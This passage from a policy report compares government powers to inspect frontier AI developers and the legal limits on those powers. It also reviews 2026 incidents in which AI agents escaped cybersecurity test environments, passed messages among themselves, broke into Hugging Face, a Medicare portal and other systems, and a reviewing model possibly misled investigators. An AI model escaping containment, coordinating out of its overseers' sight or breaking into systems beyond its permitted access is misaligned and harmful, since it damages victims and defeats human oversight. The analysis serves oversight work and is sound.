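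The developer would also choose its verifier, though the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and could refuse or revoke licences. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That gives it a strong reason to report problems. But nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and it would probably lose its licence only after the harm had happened.

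The standard of adequacy is also a problem because it is vague. A verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Competent verifiers could easily disagree about that, and the vagueness would weaken deterrence.

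The ordinary penalties are small for companies of this size. A violation costs up to $1 million, and each further day counts as a new violation. Refusing a verifier access would also cost up to $1 million a day. If Arden broke its own framework from 2 March until 15 September, the maximum would be about $197 million. Arden stood to gain €300 million from skipping the test, so the fines alone would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught.

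The bill's emergency power is much stronger. If the Secretary of Commerce determines that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. EU law has no express equivalent for internal use. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days at a time. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. But the Secretary would have to defend the order with evidence, most of it from the developer or its verifier, since Commerce officials would have no right to examine the model themselves.

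The system would also take time to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and developers would not need a verifier until a year after the first suitable one got its licence. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first assessments might not begin before mid-2028.

### American states

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on developers' own reports and give officials no right to go in and check them. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. State attorneys general can also use their general powers to demand documents from a company they are investigating, but, like the FTC, they usually need a lead first.

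The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers over safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not newly require developers to give an outside assessor access to a model's weights or code, so a state could not easily create its own inspection scheme. Because the bill refers to "new" duties, its effect on statutes already in force is open to dispute. Mollenkamp reported that the sponsors' June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which drew significant criticism. The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue over violations.

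### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, by agreement with their developers. It has no statutory power to demand a model, so a developer that refused would lose only some goodwill.

China's interim rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to cooperate when the authorities inspect them. Providers must explain where their training data came from, how it was labelled and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors technical help. Officials don't have to suspect a breach. But the rules apply to services offered to the public in China, and expressly exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Arden's use of its model from March to September would fall outside them.

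South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry demand materials from a company and send officials into its offices to examine its books and documents, but only if the ministry suspects a violation or receives a complaint. The maximum administrative fine under the Act is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to matter much to a frontier developer. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

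The table compares the main powers. The FRONTIER Act is still only a bill.

| Power | What triggers it | What officials can reach | Notice | Sanction for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, models: request for information** | On demand, to assess compliance | Documents and written answers | Deadline in the request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| **EU, models: evaluation** | Insufficient documents, or an inquiry into systemic risk | The model, including weights, code and hosting | Time limit in the decision | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
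| **EU, AI systems: inspection** | On demand | Records, staff, the system, premises in the EU | None required | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover per day |
| **US, FTC special report** | On demand | Written answers and documents | Deadline in the order | Court order and daily penalties |
| **US, FRONTIER Act: extra assessment** | At any time, for listed purposes | A private verifier's report and supporting materials | Not specified | Up to $1 million a day |
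| **California and New York** | No inspection right | Developers' own reports | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| **Britain** | The developer's agreement | Whatever the developer offers | Agreed in advance | None |
| **China** | On demand, for public services | Explanations of data and algorithms, technical help | Not specified | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| **South Korea** | Suspected violation or complaint | Documents and premises | Varies | Corrective order, then up to 30 million won |

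## Legal limits on inspection without suspicion

If a legislature let officials inspect Arden whenever they liked, Arden could ask a court to narrow the law or strike it down. American and European courts sometimes allow governments to inspect companies they don't suspect of wrongdoing. The safeguards the courts require depend on whether officials want documents or entry to the building, and on how officials chose the company.

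In the United States, the main limit is the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause, meaning facts that make it likely the evidence is there. The Supreme Court has set looser rules for regulators.

### Demands for records

The rules are loosest for documents, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950) shows. A federal court had ordered a group of salt producers to obey a ban on certain pricing practices, and the producers had filed compliance reports. More than four years later, the FTC demanded detailed new reports on their prices and terms of sale, though it had no evidence of a new violation. Two producers refused, calling the demand a fishing expedition.

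The Court sided with the FTC, comparing it to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." The demand must still be within the agency's authority and reasonably definite, and the information must be relevant.

So if Congress gave an agency authority over frontier models, the agency could probably demand all four of Arden's test results just to confirm that Arden had run the tests. A demand for every document that mentions safety might be too broad.

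Arden must also have a chance to object before anyone punishes it for refusing. A Los Angeles ordinance required hotels to keep guest records for 90 days and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the ordinance down by five votes to four because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. The Court did not require the police to suspect the hotel of anything.

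A dishonest firm could change its records during such a review. Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Ordinance Authorizing Warrantless Searches of Hotel Records* explains that an officer who reasonably suspects tampering may seize a hotel's guest register until the dispute is over. Officials could protect Arden's logs with less disruption by taking a digital fingerprint of them on the day of the demand.

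### Entering premises

In 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector, on a routine annual visit to an apartment building, learned that Roland Camara was living on the ground floor, where the building's permit didn't allow residents. Camara repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the city needed a warrant to inspect without his consent, but that inspectors didn't need evidence about his particular home. A judge could issue the warrant based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the area.

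The U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to workplace safety in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975 an OSHA inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained. The inspector said no and explained that the firm had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant and, when the inspector had none, refused to let him into the work area.

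The Court held that the statute was unconstitutional in allowing OSHA to enter businesses without a warrant. Ballotpedia's *Marshall v. Barlow's* quotes the Court's objection that this gave inspectors "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search. The Court said OSHA could get a warrant either by presenting specific evidence of a violation or by showing that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry and how often the agency wants to inspect it.

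OSHA had argued that a warrant requirement would take away the advantage of surprise, since a firm could fix or hide some hazards while the inspector went to court. The Court answered that a judge can issue a warrant without telling the firm. It also expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant.

Lower courts have accepted random selection as a neutral criterion for choosing whom to inspect. According to a Justice Department brief, one court upheld a warrant to inspect Mosher Steel partly because OSHA had picked the company by "random, nonarbitrary selection". Another court upheld a plan that targeted manufacturers in categories with high injury rates, so a neutral plan can also take account of risk.

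### A random programme for frontier developers

Suppose Congress required an agency to inspect every frontier developer at least once a year, on randomly drawn dates, and listed the records and systems that inspectors may examine. Such a law would probably meet the neutral-plan test, because no official would choose the target or the date. The agency could get its warrant in advance and arrive at Arden unannounced. In theory, random inspection deters best when the inspector is committed to a fixed rate, and the law would bind the agency to one.

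The test makes it harder for officials to choose whom to inspect by their own judgment. Pollution inspectors in Gujarat seem to have chosen plants much better than a lottery would have, but an American judge might not accept an inspector's hunch as a neutral criterion. An agency could write down the signs its inspectors look for and include them in its inspection plan, though it would lose whatever they can't put into words. It could also demand documents on a hunch, as *Morton Salt* allows, and seek a warrant if the documents suggest a violation.

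When a warrant is based on a worker's complaint, several federal appeals courts have limited the inspection to the subject of that complaint. After the engineer's letter in July, a judge might let inspectors look into the missing sabotage test but not into Arden's security. A warrant under a neutral plan could cover both.

Regulators can't use these easier warrants in place of ordinary ones in criminal cases. In 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue one for an immigration raid on a workplace, as Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant* reports. If investigators wanted to prosecute Arden's managers, they would need an ordinary warrant.

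It's less clear how courts would treat tests of an unreleased model. The cases above concern searches of rooms and papers, and running experiments on a company's servers is not quite the same. An agency would be wise to have the warrant specify the tests.

### Whether AI development is closely regulated

Some trades get less protection against inspections without a warrant. In November 1982 New York police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn under a state law that allowed routine inspections without one. Burger had no licence and no record of his vehicles. The officers checked the vehicles in the yard and found some were stolen. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the search because junkyards were a closely regulated industry, whose owners can't expect much privacy.

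Even in such an industry, a warrantless inspection has to meet three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the trade, the inspections must be necessary to that regulation, and the law must limit inspectors enough to take the place of a warrant. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), for example, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld warrantless mine inspections under a statute that required at least four inspections a year at underground mines and two at surface mines.

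The Supreme Court has recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. The majority in *Patel* refused to add hotels, warning that if ordinary licensing and safety rules were enough, almost any business would qualify. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, pointing out that officials had searched inns without warrants since the country was founded.

The historical case for applying the exception to frontier AI is much weaker than the case for inns. The industry is young, and no American statute has given officials a routine right to inspect it. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed by a group that represents businesses, argues that the exception normally requires something like hundreds of years of close government control. Google, now a frontier developer, filed a brief in *Patel* arguing that the exception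 did not apply there.

But a long history of regulation has not always been decisive. The Court acknowledged that federal control of firearms was less deeply rooted in history than control of liquor, and stressed the danger of the trade instead. It treated car junkyards as a new branch of the old business of dealing in scrap and second-hand goods. In *Patel*, it observed that nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare. Frontier AI developers would find it harder to make that claim about their own business, because several of their leaders have publicly warned of catastrophe.

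Lower courts have been more generous to regulators. Reason's *Maine Lobsterman Asks the Supreme Court To Strike Down a Rule* (2026) gives critics' account of how the category has spread to pharmacies, day-care centres, fisheries and jewellers. In November 2025 a federal appeals court relied on the category to uphold a rule requiring lobster boats to carry GPS trackers that report their position every minute. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*. That leaves the rule in place but doesn't mean the justices agree with the ruling.

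Other courts are more careful. In a challenge to Kansas's animal-inspection law, the Tenth Circuit (2024), another federal appeals court, sent the case back for a decision on whether the business was closely regulated. According to a case summary from the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the factors the court considered relevant include any history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are, and whether other jurisdictions have similar ones. Frontier AI would fit the first two factors poorly today and the third somewhat better, since the EU and China already have inspection powers.

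Legal scholars disagree about how far the administrative search doctrine should extend. Wills argues in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* that only regulatory supervision can balance the benefits and risks of frontier AI. If that is right, it would help the government meet *Burger*'s requirement that inspections be necessary. In *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, Hans (2018) worries that companies such as Uber and Airbnb are handing over more data on individuals than ever in the name of regulation. Hans disputes that the doctrine supports such demands, though it seems to at first glance. Eve Brensike Primus argued in *Disentangling Administrative Searches* (2011) that the Supreme Court had confused searches that treat everyone alike with searches of groups it thinks deserve less privacy, and had weakened the limits on both.

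A court would probably not consider frontier AI a closely regulated industry today. It might after a decade of licensing and inspections, though the Chamber objects that governments could then reduce a company's rights simply by adding rules. Congress has little reason to risk relying on the exception for closely regulated industries, because it would spare the agency only from seeking a warrant, which is easy to get with a neutral inspection plan.

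The exception matters more for a continuous feed of data, because an agency can't get a fresh warrant for every entry. New York City requires car services to report the time and place of every pick-up and drop-off. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reports that Wheely, a ride company that competes on privacy, sued over the rules and lost in April 2026. The judge also rejected Wheely's claim that the rules violated the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

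In *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* (2026), according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the judge found that car services are pervasively regulated and that Wheely could in any case have the rules reviewed in state court before paying a penalty. The Chamber argues that such a review is pointless when the rule requires companies to hand over everything indefinitely. Its web page still listed the appeal as pending in August. The outcome could affect a law that required Arden to report every change to its internal model, although a feed of permission changes would reveal much less about private individuals than a record of every taxi ride.

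### What European courts require

European human rights law also protects business premises, and the most developed case law comes from competition inspections. When the European Commission raids a company it suspects of fixing prices, its decision must state the subject and purpose of the inspection, so that the company knows what it has to cooperate with and officials cannot search for unrelated evidence. The Commission must also have sufficiently serious indications of a breach before the inspection.

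The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, enforced the first rule against the Commission in *Deutsche Bahn* (2015). In March 2011 officials inspected the German railway company over suspected discounts on electricity for trains. The Commission had told them beforehand about a separate complaint over freight terminals. They found documents about the terminals, which the Commission used to order two further inspections. The Court annulled both orders because, although officials may act on evidence they find by chance, these officials had known what else to look for. The Court rejected the company's argument that the Commission needed a judge's permission beforehand, because a company can challenge an inspection afterwards.

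Two French supermarket groups won court challenges based on the second rule in March 2023. The Commission had inspected Casino and the owner of Intermarché in 2017, relying largely on interviews with suppliers that it had not properly recorded. The Court held that the Commission could not rely on those interviews and, without them, lacked sufficient indications to justify the inspections. If Arden's engineer phoned an inspectorate instead of writing, officials would be wise to make a proper record of the call.

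Competition law allows some inspections without suspicion of a particular company. In January 2008 the European Commission opened an inquiry into the whole pharmaceutical industry with unannounced visits to several drug makers. It said it had no positive indications of wrongdoing by them. It did have evidence about the market, including a fall in the number of new medicines.

Nobody yet knows which approach the courts will apply to the AI Office's on-demand inspections of AI systems. Arden could argue that requiring indications of an infringement protects every company from arbitrary intrusion, whatever law authorizes the visit. The AI Office could answer that its powers come from product-safety law, where routine checks are normal. A published plan for choosing which companies to inspect would strengthen the Office's case, much as it would in the United States.

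Requests for information about models are legally safer, but they still need good reasons. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a long questionnaire to a cement company because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. A request under the AI Act doesn't require suspicion, but it must state its purpose, and a purpose such as "to assess compliance" might be too vague to justify hundreds of questions.

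### The right not to incriminate oneself

In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must give the European Commission facts and existing documents, even if these help to prove its guilt, but doesn't have to answer questions that would force it to admit a breach. The Commission had questioned a French chemicals company about suspected price-fixing in plastics, and the Court struck out questions about what the producers had been trying to achieve.

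The same principle would probably apply under the AI Act. The AI Office could ask Arden when its model started writing code, which tests it had finished by then and who postponed the fourth. It could not make Arden say whether it had failed to assess the model's risks as the Act requires. Arden could dispute whether it had to explain why it postponed the test. In practice, the limit would hinder the Office little, because it could establish what happened from the dates.

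American companies have less protection, because the U.S. Supreme Court found in *Oklahoma Press* (1946) that the Fifth Amendment's right against self-incrimination does not cover corporate records. Individuals do have that right, so Arden's head of research could refuse to answer questions if the answers might lead to criminal charges against them personally. The Court of Justice recognised a similar right to silence in 2021 for people facing penalties of a criminal kind. A law that threatens staff with prison may therefore make them harder to interview.

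### Trade secrets, customers' data and legal advice

A developer can also object to showing particular material, most obviously trade secrets, though governments routinely see these in other industries. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that drug companies must admit inspectors to their factories and that tax authorities can demand financial records. It adds that in those fields the government first decided what firms must do, and so what it needs to know, but it has not done this for AI. If Arden has a duty to run tests, a demand for the results is easier to defend than a demand for its training methods.

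Publishing a developer's information is a bigger legal problem than inspecting it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that a government may owe compensation if it promises to keep them confidential and then discloses them. California's law on frontier AI lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, according to ZwillGen. Inspectors need the unredacted versions, which is why the PCAOB insisted on complete audit papers in China.

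Officials can read the most sensitive material at the company's offices and take away only notes. Penalties for leaks also give the company some assurance. A US federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and loses their job. If a law allowed outside experts to serve as inspectors, it would need to extend that penalty to them.

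Inspecting customers' data raises stronger objections because customers have rights of their own. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that police carry out a search when they make technology companies hand over users' location data (Daley, 2026, *Justices Clarify Geofence Warrant Standards*). Chatbot conversations can be at least as revealing. The Legal Aid Society, which supports Wheely, warns that data may be open to further disclosure once a city agency holds it.

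Inspectors can often avoid the problem. They can find out whether Arden ran its sabotage test without reading any customer's conversations, and the logs of its internal model mostly contain the work of its own staff. To check how well a safeguard works on real requests, they can take a random sample and have someone remove the names. In 2020 the president of the EU's General Court ordered a similar compromise between the Commission and Facebook. Documents containing sensitive personal data went into a virtual data room, where a few officials could examine them with the company's lawyers present.

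Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. It doesn't protect the facts those communications describe, so Arden couldn't hide a test result by emailing it to its legal department. But if Arden asked a lawyer whether skipping the test was legal, the advice would normally be privileged in the United States. In EU competition cases, only advice from independent outside lawyers qualifies, because the Court of Justice refused in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) to extend the protection to in-house lawyers. If the company and Commission inspectors disagree about whether a document is privileged, the inspectors can seal it in an envelope and leave it unread until someone else settles the dispute.

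American companies have another reason to withhold legal advice from an agency, because sharing it can waive attorney-client privilege and let private litigants demand it too. Congress removed that risk for banks, which can give privileged documents to their supervisors without waiving the privilege toward anyone else.

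## How quickly governments learned of AI incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers admitted that their AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of the break-ins happened during the developers' own tests. Governments learned of the break-ins from the developers, the victims or the press, except in one British case where a government body was running the tests.

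The table gives the dates for four cases. The delay is the time from the start of the incident until some part of a government learned of it.

| Incident | When it happened | When those running the agent knew | When a government knew | When the public knew | Delay to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicare portal, Australia (OpenAI)** | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | 84 days |
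| **Hugging Face (OpenAI)** | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | At most 9 days |
| **Three organisations (Anthropic)** | From April | By 30 July | Before 30 July | 30 July | Up to about four months |
| **UK AI Security Institute's tests** | Late July | Within about a week | Within about a week | Within about a week | At most about a week |

### The Medicare portal

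Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

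OpenAI did not notice its agent's hack of the Medicare web portal for almost eight weeks. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the company found it during a search for misbehaviour by its models that began after the Hugging Face breach in July. Its security team had a written record by 12 August but told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

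On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived. The same day, a member of the responsible minister's staff asked whether the agency had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, and it had not.

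OpenAI was unaware of the breach for 55 of the 84 days and knew about it for the other 29. The government caused the further nine days of delay. The agency had rated the incident as low in impact, and its briefing for the minister found no regulatory implications, so even a prompt report would have moved slowly through government.

The Australian government had not itself detected the intrusion. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

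### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

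OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. A technical report OpenAI published on the same day as that account adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it.

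After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, made some repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The managers handling the incident did not understand what the messages between agents meant. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the breach. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The technical report concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

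A duty to report incidents would probably not have helped in May or June, because nobody with the authority to report had recognised an incident. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The outside researchers who later reviewed the breach had no mandate to examine the company's response.

### Other tests that went wrong

Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April. The European Commission learned of the incidents slightly earlier than the public. A Commission official says in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told it about their incidents privately before publishing.

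Google DeepMind and Meta have also had incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, cited both companies when she met the EU's scientific panel on AI on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission therefore knew of those incidents by then, but it may have learned of them earlier, so the date gives only an upper limit on the delay.

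Britain's AI Security Institute had an incident in its cybersecurity tests in late July and reported it within about a week. The institute is part of the government and was running the agents, so it did not have to wait for a company to find the problem, check the facts and decide whom to tell. It also had a simpler job than OpenAI, which was searching billions of past runs. The case is a good argument for governments doing some of their own testing, although the institute can test only the models that developers agree to give it.

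### What METR and Redwood could examine

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to review how its agents had behaved. This review came closer to an inspection than anything else that these incidents produced. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

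The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke with nine of the company's researchers. Mostly with the help of AI, they read about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

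OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, it supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a simpler, broader search, including some they already had. The reviewers then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

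That check is a good example for an inspectorate to follow, because it tested whether the company had handed over the right records. But the reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they got the larger set of records only because OpenAI was willing to provide it. They also could not run the model behind about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.

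OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed a list of seven questions with the reviewers. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. An inspector interested in timeliness would have started with the alert of 27 June and asked why the test kept running.

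OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They stand by their findings, but admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. An official with a legal right to return would not have to consider how a finding might affect the next invitation.

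Another weakness was that the reviewers relied on AI to read the transcripts. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the breach, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not have read everything by hand in six days, and an inspectorate would face the same difficulty unless it had its own models or many more people.

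Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the researchers but criticised OpenAI's terms. One argued that the review was not independent because the company had so much control over it, and suggested that the law should require companies to give access after incidents above a set severity. METR has also asked for more access. According to The Decoder, it wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data after serious incidents.

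### Months of talks over Claude Mythos

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed security experts, to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. By May the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public authority in Europe that had been able to test it directly.

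OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say whether officials had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, so the meetings do not clearly show that Anthropic refused. He also gave no details of how the Commission would keep such a model secure, which a developer could reasonably want to know before granting access.

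The Commission could not compel either company because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August. Since then it has started to build its own secure test environments, according to etailment, which cites the German technology site Heise. Without them, the Commission would find it difficult to use a legal right to test models.

### The EU's first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within four weeks of gaining the power to do so.

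Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU and followed the process from their side, and because 29 August was a Saturday. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* mentions.

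On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, but did not name them or their countries. Some were Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Later reports, including cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients.

The requests contained two sets of questions. One covered the safety and security of models, testing by outside experts, and how companies monitor models already on the market. The other covered copyright, and asked companies that had not published a summary of their training data to provide one. Mondaq applies the figure of more than 30 companies to the copyright set alone, while Boursorama applies it to the requests as a whole, so it is unclear how many developers received the safety questions.

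**Whether companies had to reply.** The letters went to providers of AI models, and a Mondaq briefing warns that these companies can be fined for ignoring a request for information. A company that stayed silent would therefore have taken a serious risk, despite the letters' voluntary-sounding title, "Simple request for information". According to the same briefing, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, although the AI Office can fine it for a misleading answer.

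The AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report of 14 October that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises. Both companies had been in contact with the Commission for weeks and had already published accounts of their incidents, so the requests are a small but direct piece of evidence on the value of compulsory powers.

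### Whether the AI Act covers an escaped test

Most of the incidents happened during tests, so the AI Act's exemption for work on models not yet on the market may cover them. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. In his view, nobody who wrote the law had foreseen agents escaping from a test.

An unnamed Commission official took a middle position, saying that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

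Scannell's reading fits the wording of the exemption better, but it has the odd result that a developer could cause damage across Europe without having to answer the AI Office's questions about it. The Commission's reading avoids this, and a court may have to choose between the two. Even if the Commission is right, it has authority over a test only after the test has gone wrong. Officials could not have used that authority in June to ask OpenAI about the agents' messages, and it would probably not cover a break-in at an Australian portal.

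### What the Commission has learned since

The companies answered the August letters, and the AI Office was still analysing the replies in November. On Friday 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about the incidents themselves. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen says the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. It also asked which models were involved.

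By her account, the August letters had asked more generally about safeguards, outside testing and monitoring. If so, the Commission waited 108 days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July before formally asking how many such incidents there had been. It had no power to ask for the first 12 of those days. After that, the law did not require it to gather evidence of a breach before asking, so the rest of the delay came from how officials chose to use their power.

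Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the AI Act requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. When she spoke, the Commission had not announced any finding that either company had broken the law, but she said it could open investigations.

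The AI Office has also set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler. These could bring it information that it would otherwise learn from the press.

### Inquiries in the United States and Australia

American officials responded with their general investigative powers. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October, twelve weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny cites.

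Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Several states were also investigating, according to Virkkunen. These inquiries may establish what happened and who was at fault, but they began too late to affect how soon anyone in government knew.

Australia's parliament got some answers by questioning executives in public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said at a Sydney hearing that the company should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted more facts, and had since learned that it was better to share partial information. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

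Kwon's explanation is plausible, since a false alarm about a government health system would have done some damage. But OpenAI could have told the Australian government what it suspected in August and kept checking. The government is considering a law that would make companies report AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome such a law.

### Which trigger would have shortened the delays

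No kind of inspection would have done much to reveal the Medicare breach in the first 55 days. OpenAI had the records but didn't know what was in them, and an inspector who visited in July would have had to find one agent's run among billions. The developer, or software monitoring its agents, had to find the breach before an inspection could help much.

The next 29 days of delay were avoidable. From 12 August, anyone who asked OpenAI for a list of the incidents in its review should have seen the Medicare portal on it. Officials with the power to inspect on demand would have had good reason to ask, because OpenAI had already announced that it was reviewing what its models had done. If they had asked every Monday, they would have known by 17 August, more than three weeks before the email. If a monthly die roll had decided whether inspectors visited, as in Arden's case, the only roll before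 the email would have been on 1 September, with a one in six chance of a visit. A duty to report within, say, three days of discovery would have been faster than either, if OpenAI had obeyed it.

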